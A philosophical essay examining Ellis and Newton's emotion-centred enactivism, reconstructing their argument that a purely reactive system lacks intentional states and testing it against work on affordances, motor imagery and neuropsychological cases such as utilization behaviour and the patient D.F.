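# Emotion, Action and Intentionality in Enactivism: Can a System That Only Responds to Inputs Have States About Anything?

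## The claim, its terms and its origin

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that treat cognition as something a living body does in dealing with its environment, rather than as the processing of inputs. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch first set out the view in full in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Ralph Ellis, of Clark Atlanta University, and Natika Newton, of Nassau Community College, have developed a version that gives emotion an unusually large role. They hold that people and other animals understand a thing through the actions it allows, and that emotion starts and directs those actions. On this account, a mind is already looking for something before any particular stimulus arrives.

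If that is right, a system that never starts anything and only responds to what reaches it is missing something. It might be missing consciousness, or something more basic, so that none of its states is about anything. Ellis and Newton tend not to separate these two conclusions, which is much of why their argument is difficult to judge.

### Aboutness, purpose and experience

Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. Franz Brentano took the word from medieval philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), where he proposed that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomenon does. Someone who judges must judge that something is so, and someone who hates must hate something. The object need not exist, as when a child fears a ghost. An intentional state is any state with intentionality, such as a belief, a perception or a fear.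 Many intentional states also have content, which is the way they represent the world as being. Such a state is true or accurate if the world is that way.

The word "intentional" is awkward in English because it normally means "on purpose". In Brentano's sense, a fear of dogs is intentional because it is directed at dogs, although nobody decides to have it. An intention to buy milk is also an intentional state, one among many kinds, and is directed at a future purchase.

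Consciousness is distinct from intentionality, which is a state's being about something. In *An Interview Regarding Enactivism* (Ellis and Maruszewski, 2024), a conversation with the Wrocław philosopher Samuel Maruszewski, Ellis explains that by consciousness he means the kind of subjective experience that people do not remember having had during a dreamless sleep. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Lisbon is in Portugal, so she has a belief about Lisbon while experiencing nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether some conscious states, such as an itch or a vague gloom, are about anything. Either way, anyone who wants to use a theory of one to explain the other has to show how the two are connected.

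### What a thing offers, and to whom

The whole argument rests on the American psychologist James Gibson's notion of an affordance. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he used the word to mean a possibility for action that something offers a particular creature. The surface of a pond affords walking to a water strider but sinking to a horse. The surface is physically the same in both cases, and the difference lies in the animal's weight and legs. An affordance is therefore a relation between a thing and a creature. It does not depend on anybody's opinion, since the horse will sink whatever it expects.

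Ellis and Newton adopt Gibson's notion of an affordance but need more than he put into it. Gibson held that an affordance remains when the creature's needs change, so a postbox still affords posting letters when a passer-by has none to post. Ellis and Newton are interested in what makes the passer-by take up one of these standing possibilities and ignore the rest. Their answer is motivation, by which they mean a system's tendency to pursue what maintains or improves its own activity, whether or not it feels anything in doing so. One can therefore accept affordances and reject everything Ellis and Newton build on them. Many enactivists are wary of Gibson because he described perception as picking up information about affordances, which sounds to them like one more input.

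### The picture that Ellis wants to reverse

Ellis argues against the view that something in the world stimulates the senses, nerves carry the effect to the brain, the brain processes it, and a conscious experience or bodily response comes last. Ellis explains the view's appeal by asking how else knowledge of the world could "get into" us.

Stimulus-response psychology, the behaviourism that dominated American laboratories in the first half of the twentieth century, recorded which stimuli produced which responses. The computational theory of mind adds an account of what happens in between, on which the brain transforms its inputs step by step according to rules, much as a computer does. Histories of psychology usually present this as a revolution because the computational theorists readmitted the inner states that the behaviourists had excluded.

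Ellis nevertheless calls the computer model a variant of the stimulus-response approach. His reason is that the direction of causes stays the same. The input comes first, and everything afterwards is its effect, however many steps of calculation lie between. In his vocabulary both models describe reaction, a change in a system that outside causes bring about. Neither describes action, which is behaviour that a system initiates from its own motivation. (What entitles him to that distinction is his theory of self-organising systems, systems that keep their pattern of activity going by selecting, rearranging and replacing their own parts.)

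This seems fair to a program that maps each input to an output and then stops. It is less clearly fair to one that maintains a running store of internal states and keeps working when no new input arrives. Ellis and Maruszewski raise a different objection to these more elaborate systems, that however complicated the computation, it could go on just as well without any experience. This objection concerns only consciousness, so it leaves open whether a chess program that could run without experience has states that are about the black queen.

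Ellis also traces the stimulus-response approach to epiphenomenalism, the older doctrine that consciousness is a side effect of brain processes and causes nothing itself. This origin is hard to accept, because many defenders of the computational theory valued it as a way to explain how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

Suppose that when someone sees a photograph of a cat, their brain builds a replica of the photograph in its own tissue. Ellis (2023), in *Action, Embodied Mind, and Life World*, also points out that this would explain no more than putting a paper copy inside the skull would. A photograph understands nothing, and making the replica out of neurons does not change that. Adding a small viewer in the head to look at the replica raises the same question about the viewer, who would need a smaller viewer in its own head, and so on without end. Ellis concludes with both of his claims,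 that the replica would not explain how people understand what the picture means and that it would not explain how they are conscious of it.

The regress is a problem for anyone who thinks that perceiving consists in having a picture in the head, but most computational theorists do not think this. They would say that a pattern in the brain represents a cat because of what normally causes it and what the rest of the brain then does with it, and that nobody has to look at the pattern. Ellis's argument from the photograph does not address that answer, so he needs the rest of his theory to respond to it.

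He proposes reversing the order, so that action comes first. A blind person has to move a stick before it can reveal the shape of a kerb. Similarly, the creature begins by trying to do something, and it learns about its surroundings from where the attempt succeeds and where it meets resistance. Beforehand, the creature is in a state of motivated anticipation, which means that it is looking for or expecting something because that thing matters to it.

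### Where Ellis and Newton stand among the enactivists

Enactivists all look to living activity to understand minds, but they disagree about much else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* distinguishes three main varieties. Original enactivism, the view of Varela, Thompson and Rosch and those who extend their work, begins with biology. An organism keeps itself alive, and in doing so it makes its surroundings good or bad for it. Sucrose, for example, counts as food only because bacteria and other creatures live on it. Later members of this school call this way of relating to one's surroundings sense-making. Sensorimotor enactivism, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë put forward in 2001, is mainly a theory of perception. Someone looking at a tomato gets light only from its front but sees a solid, rounded thing. O'Regan and Noë explain this by the viewer's practical knowledge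 of how the view would change if the tomato or the viewer moved. Radical enactivism, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend, holds that basic minds engage with the world in a directed way that has no content, and that content arises only when people master shared practices such as language.

These schools also disagree about how aboutness relates to experience. Varela, Thompson and Rosch objected to drawing a fundamental distinction between intentionality and consciousness. They described intentionality as the directedness of action towards situations that are not yet actual. Hutto and Myin see no necessary connection between intentionality and consciousness, and allow that a creature can direct itself at the world with no experience of doing so. Enactivism in general therefore doesn't settle whether an unconscious system could have states about anything.

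Ellis and Newton are closest to original enactivism, because they too ground the mind in the way a living system organises itself. They give emotion a larger and more definite role than Varela, Thompson and Rosch did in 1991, though later writers in that school, such as Giovanna Colombetti, have moved in the same direction. They differ more sharply from other enactivists over mental images. Original enactivists deny that cognition consists in building representations of the world, and Hutto and Myin deny that basic minds have contentful representations. In *Understanding and Self-Organization*, Newton (2017) calls her theory enactivist and in the same sentence stresses the role of "action representations, or mental models". She and Ellis mainly mean action imagery, which is imagining doing something, often without noticing, by starting a motor command and holding it back.

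This is probably consistent with the attack on the photograph in the head. Such an image comes from a creature's own readiness to act, not from copying the retina, and it needs no inner viewer because having the image is already a way of beginning to act. But Hutto and Myin would ask how the image comes to be right or wrong about the thing in front of the creature. They call this the hard problem of content and raise it against everyone who attributes content to basic minds. Saying that the image is motor rather than visual does not solve it.

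Newton and Ellis also differ in emphasis. For Newton, enactivism is the view that cognition is a mode of human activity. Ellis is stricter. He thinks that if even purely reactive activity counts as "action", the word "enactive" means nothing and the old stimulus-response theories can continue under a new name.

### How the theory came about

Ellis trained in phenomenology, the tradition that studies the mind by carefully describing experience from the subject's point of view. He began teaching at Clark Atlanta in 1985. He has also been a social worker in Pittsburgh and Atlanta, and he has long practised "focusing", the philosopher Eugene Gendlin's method of attending to feelings that a person cannot yet put into words. Newton is mainly an analytic philosopher but had read the phenomenologists closely.

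Newton's side of the theory was in print by the early 1990s. In *The sensorimotor theory of cognition*, Newton (1993) used research on movement and the idea of mental models to explain the part language plays in thought. In her book *Foundations of Understanding*, Newton (1996) asked how symbols, in the head or on paper, can mean something to the person who uses them, whereas philosophers had been asking how symbols can refer to states of affairs in the world. She answered that the essence of intentionality is conscious understanding, which is rooted in having a body and using it to reach goals.

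Ellis instead began by asking whether any system can really start its own actions, given that physical causes are at work in all its parts. By his own account, he first satisfied himself that self-organising systems can, and then discovered that Newton already had a theory of understanding based on action. He was drawn to her view that humans, unlike machines, feel motives to act on their environment and understand it through those motives.

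Ellis and Newton then wrote *Three paradoxes of phenomenal consciousness* (1998) together. It starts from the "explanatory gap", the problem that for any physical account of consciousness, it seems conceivable that everything in the account could happen, with the same information processing, without consciousness. They tried to close the gap by addressing three features of experience that look out of place in a physical world. Colours and sounds seem to be both in things and in the mind. The present moment seems to have some duration. And people feel free to direct their attention, although attention and the emotions that guide it have physical causes. The proposed solution depends on an order of events that Ellis still defends. The organism's interested anticipation generates sensory and bodily imagery before the brain processes the sensory input. The activity that the senses set off then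 resonates with this imagery.

*Curious Emotions* (Ellis, 2005) made emotion central. A reviewer for Metapsychology quotes the book's definition of an emotion as a process by which an organism monitors how well it is maintaining its motivated patterns and forms a sense of what it needs to do about its surroundings. This definition does not require the organism to feel the emotion. According to the publisher's summary, emotions are about the self-initiated actions of living systems and are not responses to outside events, and consciousness is "more about motivated anticipation than reaction to inputs".

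In *How the Mind Uses the Brain* (2010), Ellis and Newton treat consciousness and intentionality as parts of one thing to explain. Jakub Matyja, in his review of the book, quotes their stated aim of a theory "of consciousness and intentionality" centred on emotionally motivated action imagery. The philosopher Robert Hanna, who also reviewed it, says its main thesis is that the conscious, intentional mind is essentially active, alive, emotive and embodied.

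Since then Ellis has applied the theory to ethics and politics, beginning with *The Moral Psychology of Internal Conflict* (2018). In the 2023 book he uses it to explain why people seek out disinformation that suits them. *The central role of emotion-driven self-organization in consciousness* (Ellis, 2025), his most recent statement of the theory, connects it with research on neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to rewire itself, and considers what this might mean for treating patients.

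### The argument in numbered steps

Neither Ellis nor Newton presents the argument as a list of premises, so the version below is a reconstruction from claims they make in different places.

1. An object's meaning for a subject depends on the actions it affords that subject.
2. To grasp an affordance, a subject must act on the object or imagine acting on it.
3. Action, unlike reaction, starts from the system's own motivation.
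4. Emotion supplies and directs that motivation.
5. So a system that only reacts has no intentional states.

The first premise appears almost word for word in the summary of *Curious Emotions*, although there it follows an "if". Newton supports it on the grounds that a person faced with any object needs to know what it is for and how to use or avoid it. She is also the main source for premise (2), since she holds that understanding a thing involves imagery of dealing with it. The other two premises come more from Ellis than from her.

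By (3), a system that only reacts never acts. If imagining an action means starting one and holding it back, then imagining needs a motive as much as acting does, so the system doesn't imagine acting either. By (2), it therefore grasps no affordances, and by (1), no object has any meaning for it.

The reconstruction works only if "depends" in (1) means that there is no meaning at all without a grasp of affordances. If the affordances of an apple make up only part of what it means to someone, a reactive system might still have the other part.

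Premise (4) has not been used so far, because the steps about acting and imagining don't mention emotion. Emotion matters for a stronger conclusion, that a system without emotion has no intentional states even if it is active and self-directed. To reach that conclusion, Ellis needs emotion to be behind every motive. He is a little hesitant about this in the 2023 book, where he allows that there can be motivation without emotion and then adds, "or at least without any conscious feeling of emotion". The qualified version is compatible with the theory, but motivation without any emotion at all would be hard to reconcile with it.

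### The step that is missing

The premises so far show, at best, that nothing means anything to a system that only reacts. Line (5) is the stronger claim that none of such a system's states is about anything. A search of the texts for an argument from the first claim to the second mostly turns up arguments about consciousness.

Ellis (2008) plainly states the guiding theme of the papers he introduces in *Consciousness, Emotion, and Self-Organization*, which is that consciousness occurs only in systems that are active rather than reactive. The 1998 paper is about the explanatory gap, the 2025 article has "consciousness" in its title, and Ellis's main criticism of computers in the 2024 interview is that they have no experience. Newton's 2017 article is about what it is like for a person to have an understanding of something, whether or not that understanding is correct.

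The closest remark to line (5) is in the 2023 book: "with no enaction, no knowledge of the world." This bears on intentionality, since knowledge is always about something. But it is a weaker claim than line (5), because a system could lack knowledge and still have states about the world, all of them mistaken or unfounded. For example, people who believed that the sun goes round the earth did not know it, since it is false, but their belief was still about the sun.

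One way to reach (5) is to add that intentionality requires consciousness. Newton comes close to saying this in her 1996 book, where she claims that the essence of intentionality is conscious understanding. If she is right, and if only active systems are conscious, then a purely reactive system has no intentional states. But Ellis seems unable to accept the addition in its simple form. The first chapter of *Curious Emotions* is titled "Preconscious Emotional Intentionality", so he believes that some states are about things before anyone is conscious of them. The sleeping woman's belief about Lisbon is also a problem for the addition, because she has the belief while she is unconscious.

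A weaker form of the addition would allow for both of these cases. John Searle has argued that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. The sleeper's belief could become conscious when she wakes, and perhaps a preconscious emotion could too. A system with no consciousness would have no states of that sort, so (5) would follow. But Hutto and Myin reject any such tie between the two properties, and premises (1) to (4) give them no reason to accept one.

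The other way leaves out consciousness and adds the premise that a state is about an object only if the object means something to the system in that state. Together with the premises about affordances and action, this yields (5) directly. A map of Lisbon seems to be a counterexample, since it is about Lisbon although Lisbon means nothing to it. The standard reply is that the map is about Lisbon only because people read it that way, and that (5) concerns only states that are about something in their own right. That reply is reasonable for maps, but it will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks that an inner state can be about an object simply because it reliably occurs with that object and guides what the system does, whether or not anything matters to the system. In 1996 Newton stopped asking how symbols refer, which is that philosopher's question, and asked how they mean something to their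 users. Her answer to the second question could be correct without settling the first, unless she or Ellis can also show that nothing refers until it matters to someone.

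## Understanding an object through what one could do with it

The first two premises come mainly from Newton. They are that an object's meaning for someone depends on its affordances (what that person could do with it), and that grasping an affordance requires acting or imagining acting. The understanding she wants to explain need not be correct. Someone who mistakes a rock for a mushroom still has an understanding of it.

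### From a goal to a feeling of understanding

Suppose a woman at a gym sees an unfamiliar kind of machine and wants to know how to use it. With that goal, she looks for where the feet and arms might go, which gives her the outline of a plan. Her brain turns the plan into a motor command, an instruction that would move particular muscles, but inhibits it before it reaches them. She stands still but has action imagery, a sense of how the push would feel and which way the bar would travel. If the imagery is coherent, she feels that she knows what to do with the machine. For Newton, the experience of understanding is this feeling that the possible actions are clear and available. If the imagery breaks down, she is puzzled, and the discomfort makes her try another plan.

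Newton draws on Marc Jeannerod, a French neuroscientist who studied imagined movement, for the claim that the command is started and stopped. She supports the rest of her account largely by asking readers what they find themselves doing.

The woman could instead ask an attendant, who tells her to step on the pedals and hold the bars. Newton denies that this is a separate way of understanding the machine, because the woman has to imagine the movements to find out whether she can follow the instructions. Otherwise she has only learnt which words go with which, like the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who matches Chinese characters by rule. That seems right for a machine made to be pushed by a body. But the attendant may add that the machine came from Finland and that the gym is still paying for it, and it is hard to see what movements she would need to imagine to understand that.

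In her other example, Newton asks whether you can reach the vase on top of the bookcase. She expects most people to notice themselves imagining a stretch, perhaps on tiptoe. If that leaves them unsure, they can walk over and try. Newton admits that someone who knew all the measurements could calculate the answer instead, but she replies that arithmetic has its own roots in action. A more serious limitation, it seems to me, is that whether one can reach a vase is already a question about an affordance.

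People answer the question by imagining a reach. This supports premise (2), but it does not show that they also rely on an imagined reach to know that the object up there is a vase.

It is also unclear how conscious the imagery has to be. Newton says in her 2017 article that understanding involves conscious imagery, except with very familiar things, where a faint trace of the original "aha" is enough. In *Representation in Theories of Embodied Cognition*, Newton (2003) answered people who report no such imagery by saying that the images need not be fully conscious and that brain scans could settle the matter. The choice affects which of the two claims she can support. If the imagery must be conscious, her theory explains conscious understanding but not unconscious beliefs. If it can be unconscious, the theory might explain intentionality in general, but then what people notice at the bookcase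 is weak evidence for it, and it has to rest mostly on brain data.

### What imagined movement shares with real movement

Jeannerod held that an imagined movement is a real action in every respect except that the person doesn't carry it out. Ellis and Newton sometimes put this too strongly. In *Enactivism and the New Teleology*, Ellis (2014) writes that imagining an action activates "most of the same brain processes" as doing it, then says in the next sentence that it involves all of them.

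It is doubtful that most of the brain volume recruited in imagining movements is also recruited in making them. Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, pooled 697 brain-imaging papers to map the regions that people reliably use when imagining movements, making them, and doing working-memory tasks, which involve holding and altering information in mind. Movement recruited 28 per cent of the volume that imagery recruits, and working memory recruited 60 per cent. These figures exaggerate the contrast because the movement map was the smallest of the three and could have covered at most about 69 per cent of the imagery map. When the researchers matched the maps for size, the figures were 32 per cent for movement and 36 per cent for working memory.

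Other findings point the same way. As Van Caenegem and colleagues report, doing mental arithmetic makes an imagined movement take longer but has no such effect on a real one. Recordings from inside the motor cortex during imagined wrist movements showed some activity that also occurs in real movement, and some that occurs only in imagery and sends no command to the muscles. (*What networks in the brain system sustain imagination*, by contrast, describes the primary motor neurons as silent during imagery, so even this is unsettled.)

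Newton needs action imagery to begin as a motor command, but she doesn't need imagining a movement and making it to be identical processes. The motor-cognitive model, the main rival to Jeannerod's theory, still allows that imagined and real movements share their early planning, but it denies that inhibition is the only difference between them.

But no amount of overlap would show that understanding requires imagery. Researchers in these experiments ask people to imagine moving, so they learn what happens in the brain when people do that, but not whether people do it every time they understand a chair. Two other kinds of evidence come closer. *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup* reports motor effects of seeing an object that did not depend on the experimenters' instructions, although such effects sometimes vary with the context. Newton cites a speaker who said "she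 chases him out again" while swinging her arm, describing a cartoon in which Granny chases Sylvester the cat with an umbrella. The speaker had not mentioned the umbrella, so she was evidently thinking of the swing. But she was describing a physical movement, and a speaker explaining something abstract, such as inflation, might not have moved her arms.

### Patients who use whatever they see

In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal-lobe damage who felt compelled to grasp and use the objects he presented. When Ellis and Maruszewski discuss the condition, Ellis treats it as evidence about healthy people too. On his account, a healthy person who sees a coffee cup forms the imagery of drinking but inhibits the command to drink. The patient forms the same imagery but does not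 inhibit the command, so he drinks. Ellis adds that these patients cannot understand an object without physically acting on it.

The first part of this is plausible, and Lhermitte too thought that the frontal lobes normally inhibit such responses. But the condition is less uniform than Ellis's description suggests. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) describes three ways of eliciting it. An examiner can put an object in the patient's hands, leave one nearby while the patient does something else, or uncover objects while the patient is describing an everyday activity. When Besnard and colleagues tried all three on 30 patients with frontal damage, 3 patients used the object put in their hands, none used the object left nearby, and 12 used the uncovered objects. Some patients with the condition also perform normally on standard tests of inhibition, which led Besnard's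 group to suspect that the problem is instead a social one, in which patients fail to work out what the examiner wants.

That suspicion has some basis, since a person who silently hands over a glass might well seem to be asking for something. Lhermitte wrote that for these patients the presentation of an object implies an order to use it. The suspicion fits less well with the patient whom Shallice and colleagues studied in *The origins of utilization behaviour*. He picked up irrelevant objects that nobody had drawn his attention to, even when he had other tasks to do, and most often in the short gaps between tasks. Shallice proposes that seeing a familiar object triggers a familiar routine, and that the supervisory system that normally overrides such routines has failed.

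All these explanations allow that objects prompt actions in healthy people too, and that part of Ellis's case seems sound. But none of them implies that the patient understands the object through the prompted action. A patient might start to drink because he recognises a cup, or he might recognise it by starting to drink, and his behaviour would look the same either way. To tell which, one would have to hold his hands and see whether he still knew what the cup was. A case that Iaccarino and colleagues describe suggests that he might. After a left frontal stroke, an old woman called out the names of the objects in the room when other people were present. She too had lost some control over her responses, but the objects prompted her to name them.

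### Gibson's simpler account

Ellis presents Newton's theory as building on Gibson, but Gibson thought that people perceive affordances directly, without imagery. In his account, the structure of the light reaching the eye depends on the layout of the surroundings, and a perceptual system that has become attuned to this structure can pick up what the surroundings allow. A person can therefore see that a stair is climbable without imagining climbing it.

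In 1984 the psychologist William Warren showed tall and short men pictures of stairs and asked which ones they could climb in the normal way. Both groups put the limit at a step height of about 0.88 times their own leg length, close to the true limit. So people judge stairs in relation to their own bodies. Gibson and Newton would both expect this result, so it doesn't show whether the men saw the limit, as Gibson would say, or imagined taking the step, as Newton would.

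Gibson's account seems to fit familiar things better. Someone running downstairs has no obvious need to imagine each step before taking it. Newton can reply that the imagery is faint or unconscious, but if a trace of an old "aha" counts as an image, it is hard to say what observation would favour her account over Gibson's. Her account does better with the gym machine, where the woman can't tell by looking what she could do with it and has to try out possibilities in her head.

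If Gibson is right about even the familiar cases, premise (2) is too strong, because a creature can grasp some affordances without acting on the object or imagining doing so. This does little to show that a wholly passive system could grasp them, because Gibson's perceivers find out about their surroundings by moving their eyes, heads and bodies. He too makes perception depend on activity, though not on imagined activity aimed at the object.

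### Seeing the cup before grasping it

A person must register how wide a cup is to see that it will fit in their hand. The brain therefore seems to represent the cup's size and shape before working out the affordance, which would make at least some content independent of action.

One can build a reply from Newton's 2003 paper. She says there that part of an action image represents an object if it plays the object's role in a simulated action, and can do so because it corresponds to the object in some suitable way, such as in its spatial relations. Seeing a cup leaves a pattern in the visual cortex, but she calls such patterns traces and denies that they represent anything until someone uses them. So the brain has a trace of the cup's width early on, but this trace becomes content only when the person uses it in a real or imagined reach.

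This is consistent, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. Both sides agree that something in the brain must track the cup's width before an imagined reach can use that information. They disagree about whether reliable tracking is enough to make that brain state about the cup. Newton's definition excludes this possibility but doesn't show that it is false.

Studies of people with brain damage test more directly whether recognising things and acting on them are the same ability. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied D.F., a woman who could no longer recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She did badly when asked to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand approached. She also opened her fingers to the right width for blocks whose widths she could not tell apart. People with optic ataxia, which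 usually follows damage to the parietal lobes, have roughly the opposite problem: they can say what an object is and which way it points, but they misdirect their hands when they reach for it. Milner and Goodale concluded that one visual pathway serves recognition and another guides action.

D.F. could post the card through an opening without knowing the opening's shape, so successfully acting on a shape isn't enough for understanding it. Newton could answer that this is the wrong kind of action, because her theory concerns what a thing is for, and opening the fingers to the right width is the same for a cup as for a block of wood. D.F.'s behaviour supports this answer, since she gripped household tools deftly but often by the wrong end. She didn't know how a tool was used, and so had no idea what it was. She could also sometimes copy the slant of a line that she couldn't describe, apparently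 by imagining her hand tracing it, which closely fits Newton's theory.

Optic ataxia is harder to reconcile with Newton's view. Jeannerod himself helped to describe a woman with parietal damage who opened her hand too wide for plain cylinders but did better with familiar objects of a similar size, such as a lipstick. Knowing what an object was seems to have helped her act on it, which reverses the order that premise (1) suggests. Newton can reply that the woman had learnt what a lipstick was by using lipsticks, but that would only explain how she acquired the knowledge. She kept that knowledge even though her control of reaching was damaged.

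The two pathways are less clearly divided than this suggests. The psychologist Thomas Schenk has argued that D.F. relied partly on feeling the object at the end of each reach, and people with optic ataxia often reach much better for things they are looking at directly. Even so, these cases show that a person can lose much of one ability and keep much of the other.

### Actions that one's own body cannot perform

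People with apraxia, which is commonly caused by a stroke, have the strength to use a hammer but make the wrong movements with it. Across groups of patients, trouble using tools and trouble recognising them tend to occur together, as Newton would expect. But Gioia Negri and colleagues reported in 2007 that some individual patients who used objects badly had no trouble recognising the objects or other people's gestures with them.

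Newton's best answer is that these patients learnt about hammers when they could still use them, and may still be able to imagine actions they can no longer carry out. People born without arms have no such history. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested five people born with severely shortened or missing arms and found that they recognised and predicted other people's hand actions as quickly and accurately as people with ordinary arms.

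Many such people grasp things with great skill using their feet or mouths. Newton allows simple bodily patterns to apply to very different situations, so she can say that someone who picks up a pen with her toes already has the pattern for understanding a hand that picks one up. But this makes premise (2) much vaguer, because it now requires only that a person have some bodily experience resembling the action she is watching, not that she imagine the action itself. And if imagining the actual movement contributed much, one would expect people who have never made it to do at least a little worse. Lingnau and Downing (2024), in *Action Understanding*, conclude that people understand the actions they see through several different mechanisms and brain systems, which seems easier to reconcile with the results.

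### Shoes, sums and stars

To explain how we understand things a body can't handle, Newton begins with an infant who sees a toy and grabs it. The infant understands the pattern "reach, grasp, pull" because she produces it herself to get what she wants. When she is older and hears that someone will take her to buy shoes, she can understand the outing as the same pattern on a larger scale. Going to the shop is reaching, choosing and buying the shoes is grasping, and wearing them home is pulling.

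Newton finds the pattern in arithmetic too. To add 123 and 789, a child adds 3 and 9, writes down 2, carries the 1 to the next column, and adds it to the 2 and the 8. "Carry" is a metaphor from moving things. Similarly, adding is putting something into a collection, and dividing is separating a collection into groups.

The metaphor probably helps children learn the procedure, but many learn to carry the 1 to the right place without understanding that it stands for ten. These children have reached, grasped and pulled as well as any others in the class. They lack an idea of place value, which the action pattern doesn't supply.

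Ellis extends the theory to logic. Someone who expects that a thing will fall over if she throws a ball at it is close, he says, to believing that it *would* fall over if she *were* to throw one. Action imagery explains this step rather well. She starts the throw in imagination, holds back the command to move, and keeps the expected result, even though she hasn't thrown anything. With practice she can ask what would happen in all sorts of situations, and Ellis thinks this is how people learn which inferences they can rely on.

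The two kinds of "if" have similar meanings when the speaker is considering her own next move, but they differ more clearly when she talks about the past. Philosophers often illustrate this with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because somebody certainly shot him. It doesn't follow that if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, someone else *would have*. Holding back an imagined throw doesn't reveal this difference, so a person must come to understand it some other way.

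Ellis and Newton also cite research linking abstract reasoning with the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Newton calls this an exciting confirmation. The link is at least suggestive, but the cerebellum might help with timing or sequence in both cases. Reasoning would then share some mechanisms with movement without being about movement.

Newton's account works best for abstractions about possible moves, such as an attack in chess. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that a chess master and a novice could have the same picture of a board in mind, though only the master would represent one piece as attacking another. He concluded that the master's extra knowledge wasn't imagery. Newton replies that images need not be visual, and that the master also imagines how the pieces could move, with a touch of aggression on one side and fear on the other. Those feelings may not be necessary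 for understanding the attack.

People can steer ships by stars and look at them through telescopes, so stars have some meaning on Newton's account. But someone could do just the same things with two stars and still believe that one is much hotter than the other. Nothing she could do with them accounts for this difference in her beliefs. Numbers cause less trouble than one might expect, because imagined sorting could in principle distinguish 7,921 from 7,919. One can sort 7,921 objects into 89 groups of 89, but 7,919 objects won't go into equal groups except singly or all together. In practice, though, people work with the numerals according to rules instead of imagining nearly eight thousand objects.

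The past raises a separate difficulty because nobody can act on it. Newton discusses a woman who remembers the ocean at Fire Island last August while deciding whether to rent a cottage on Lake Michigan next year. Newton says the memory now has an entirely new content and represents future possibilities. This describes well how people use memories to make plans, but it works less well for a woman who simply wonders whether the sea was rough that August. Her thought is about the past, and it can be correct or incorrect even if she never goes on holiday again.

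Some enactivists try to explain thoughts about absent things without internal representations. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, combine Gibson's psychology with original enactivism. They begin with a man who has to catch the 17.30 train. The train is absent all afternoon, but he deals with it by looking at his watch, leaving the office on time and taking his usual route to the station. At each point he responds to something present, and the longer activity of getting home organises the shorter ones. They argue that much of what looks like thinking about absent things consists in extended activity of this kind.

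Remembering a childhood bedroom doesn't fit that description, since the person may be sitting still with nothing relevant around him. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that he is pretending to do what he once did when he looked round the room. If perceiving the room was a skilled activity with no representational content, pretending to do it has none either. This is close to Newton's account of action imagery, except that she thinks the imagery represents something and they think it doesn't.

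Their proposal is about intentionality and would apply whether or not the remembering was conscious. It makes it easier to believe that remembering is something people do. But it is still unclear why the pretended looking is directed at that bedroom and not at another one like it. They appeal to the match between a person's readiness to act and the affordances available around him, but a poster that came down decades ago is no longer available. They only sketch an account of abstract thought, in which children learn from other people's language to notice similarities that no one could simply see, and they acknowledge that the details are still to come.

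### How much of meaning depends on affordances?

"Depends" in premise (1) could mean that affordances are part of what an object means to someone, that people first acquire meanings through action, or that affordances are all there is to meaning.

The evidence supports the claim that knowing what one could do with an object is part of understanding it, at least for objects of a size one can handle. Seeing a cup tends to prepare an action, imagined movements share some of their planning with real ones, and D.F. lost track of what tools were for when she could no longer recognise their shapes. Pezzulo, who is sympathetic to action-based theories, claims only that "a substantial part of thinking and cognition" depends on motor processes (*Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge*, 2011). A computational theorist can accept this limited claim without giving up anything important.

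The claim that meaning consists entirely of affordances looks false. The example of the two stars is evidence against it, and so is Newton's own shoe example, in which a child experiences the red of the shoes and can name it, but cannot understand it through any action pattern. Newton holds that colours come attached to objects that the child does understand through action. Even so, a child who knows that the shoes are red knows something that isn't an affordance.

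Newton may be mainly interested in how people acquire meanings. *Foundations of Understanding* traces a path from basic actions, through the idea of an objective world, to language and abstract symbols, and Ellis says that infants identify things by whether they afford sucking or throwing. There is some good evidence for this. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-old babies Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys before they were able to grasp. The babies then watched someone else reach for a toy, and looked longer when she changed her goal than when she changed only the path of her hand. Babies who hadn't yet used the mittens did not, so a few minutes of action had apparently changed what the others understood.

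This shows that people can learn through action, but not that action is necessary. The people born without arms evidently learnt about hand actions in some other way, perhaps by watching. Pezzulo, Vosgerau and colleagues favour an action-based approach to development, but say that a comprehensive theory of cognitive development is still lacking. They count a child's self-directed exploration as active, along with its movements. If looking around counts as action, the acquisition claim becomes much easier to defend but much harder to test, because every baby looks around.

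The acquisition claim is the one worth defending for Ellis and Newton's larger argument. Even if affordances are not all of meaning, it would be enough that a system that had never acted could never have come to understand anything, including things that afford it nothing. Studies of people cannot show whether this is true, because there is no one who has never acted to serve as a comparison. Even a person born without arms has sucked, kicked, turned her head and gone after what she wanted.

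## What separates an action from a reaction

According to premise (3), an action starts from a system's own motivation, while a reaction is caused from outside. But everything an animal does has physical causes that, traced back far enough, all lie outside the animal. Ellis therefore has to say what it means for an animal to start something. His answer depends on neither intentionality nor consciousness. He points out that the human body regulates its blood pressure without awareness, and that an embryo develops purposefully before it is conscious. If the distinction holds, someone arguing for either of his conclusions can use it.

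### Keeping a pattern going

Pressing a switch turns on a lamp only if the bulb works and the circuit is complete. Ellis calls these background conditions. If the bulb has blown, the lamp can't replace it. A self-organising system, he argues, tends as a whole to rearrange its parts to supply the conditions that a needed small-scale process requires. If one chemical reaction fails, another route to the same result becomes available.

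A thermostat looks more like an organism than a lamp does, because it corrects itself. When the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a contact, the boiler starts, and the room warms until the strip bends back. But if someone removes the strip, the thermostat stops working and does nothing to replace it or manage without it. Ellis says the thermostat doesn't "care" whether it achieves its objective, in a sense of "care" that doesn't involve consciousness.

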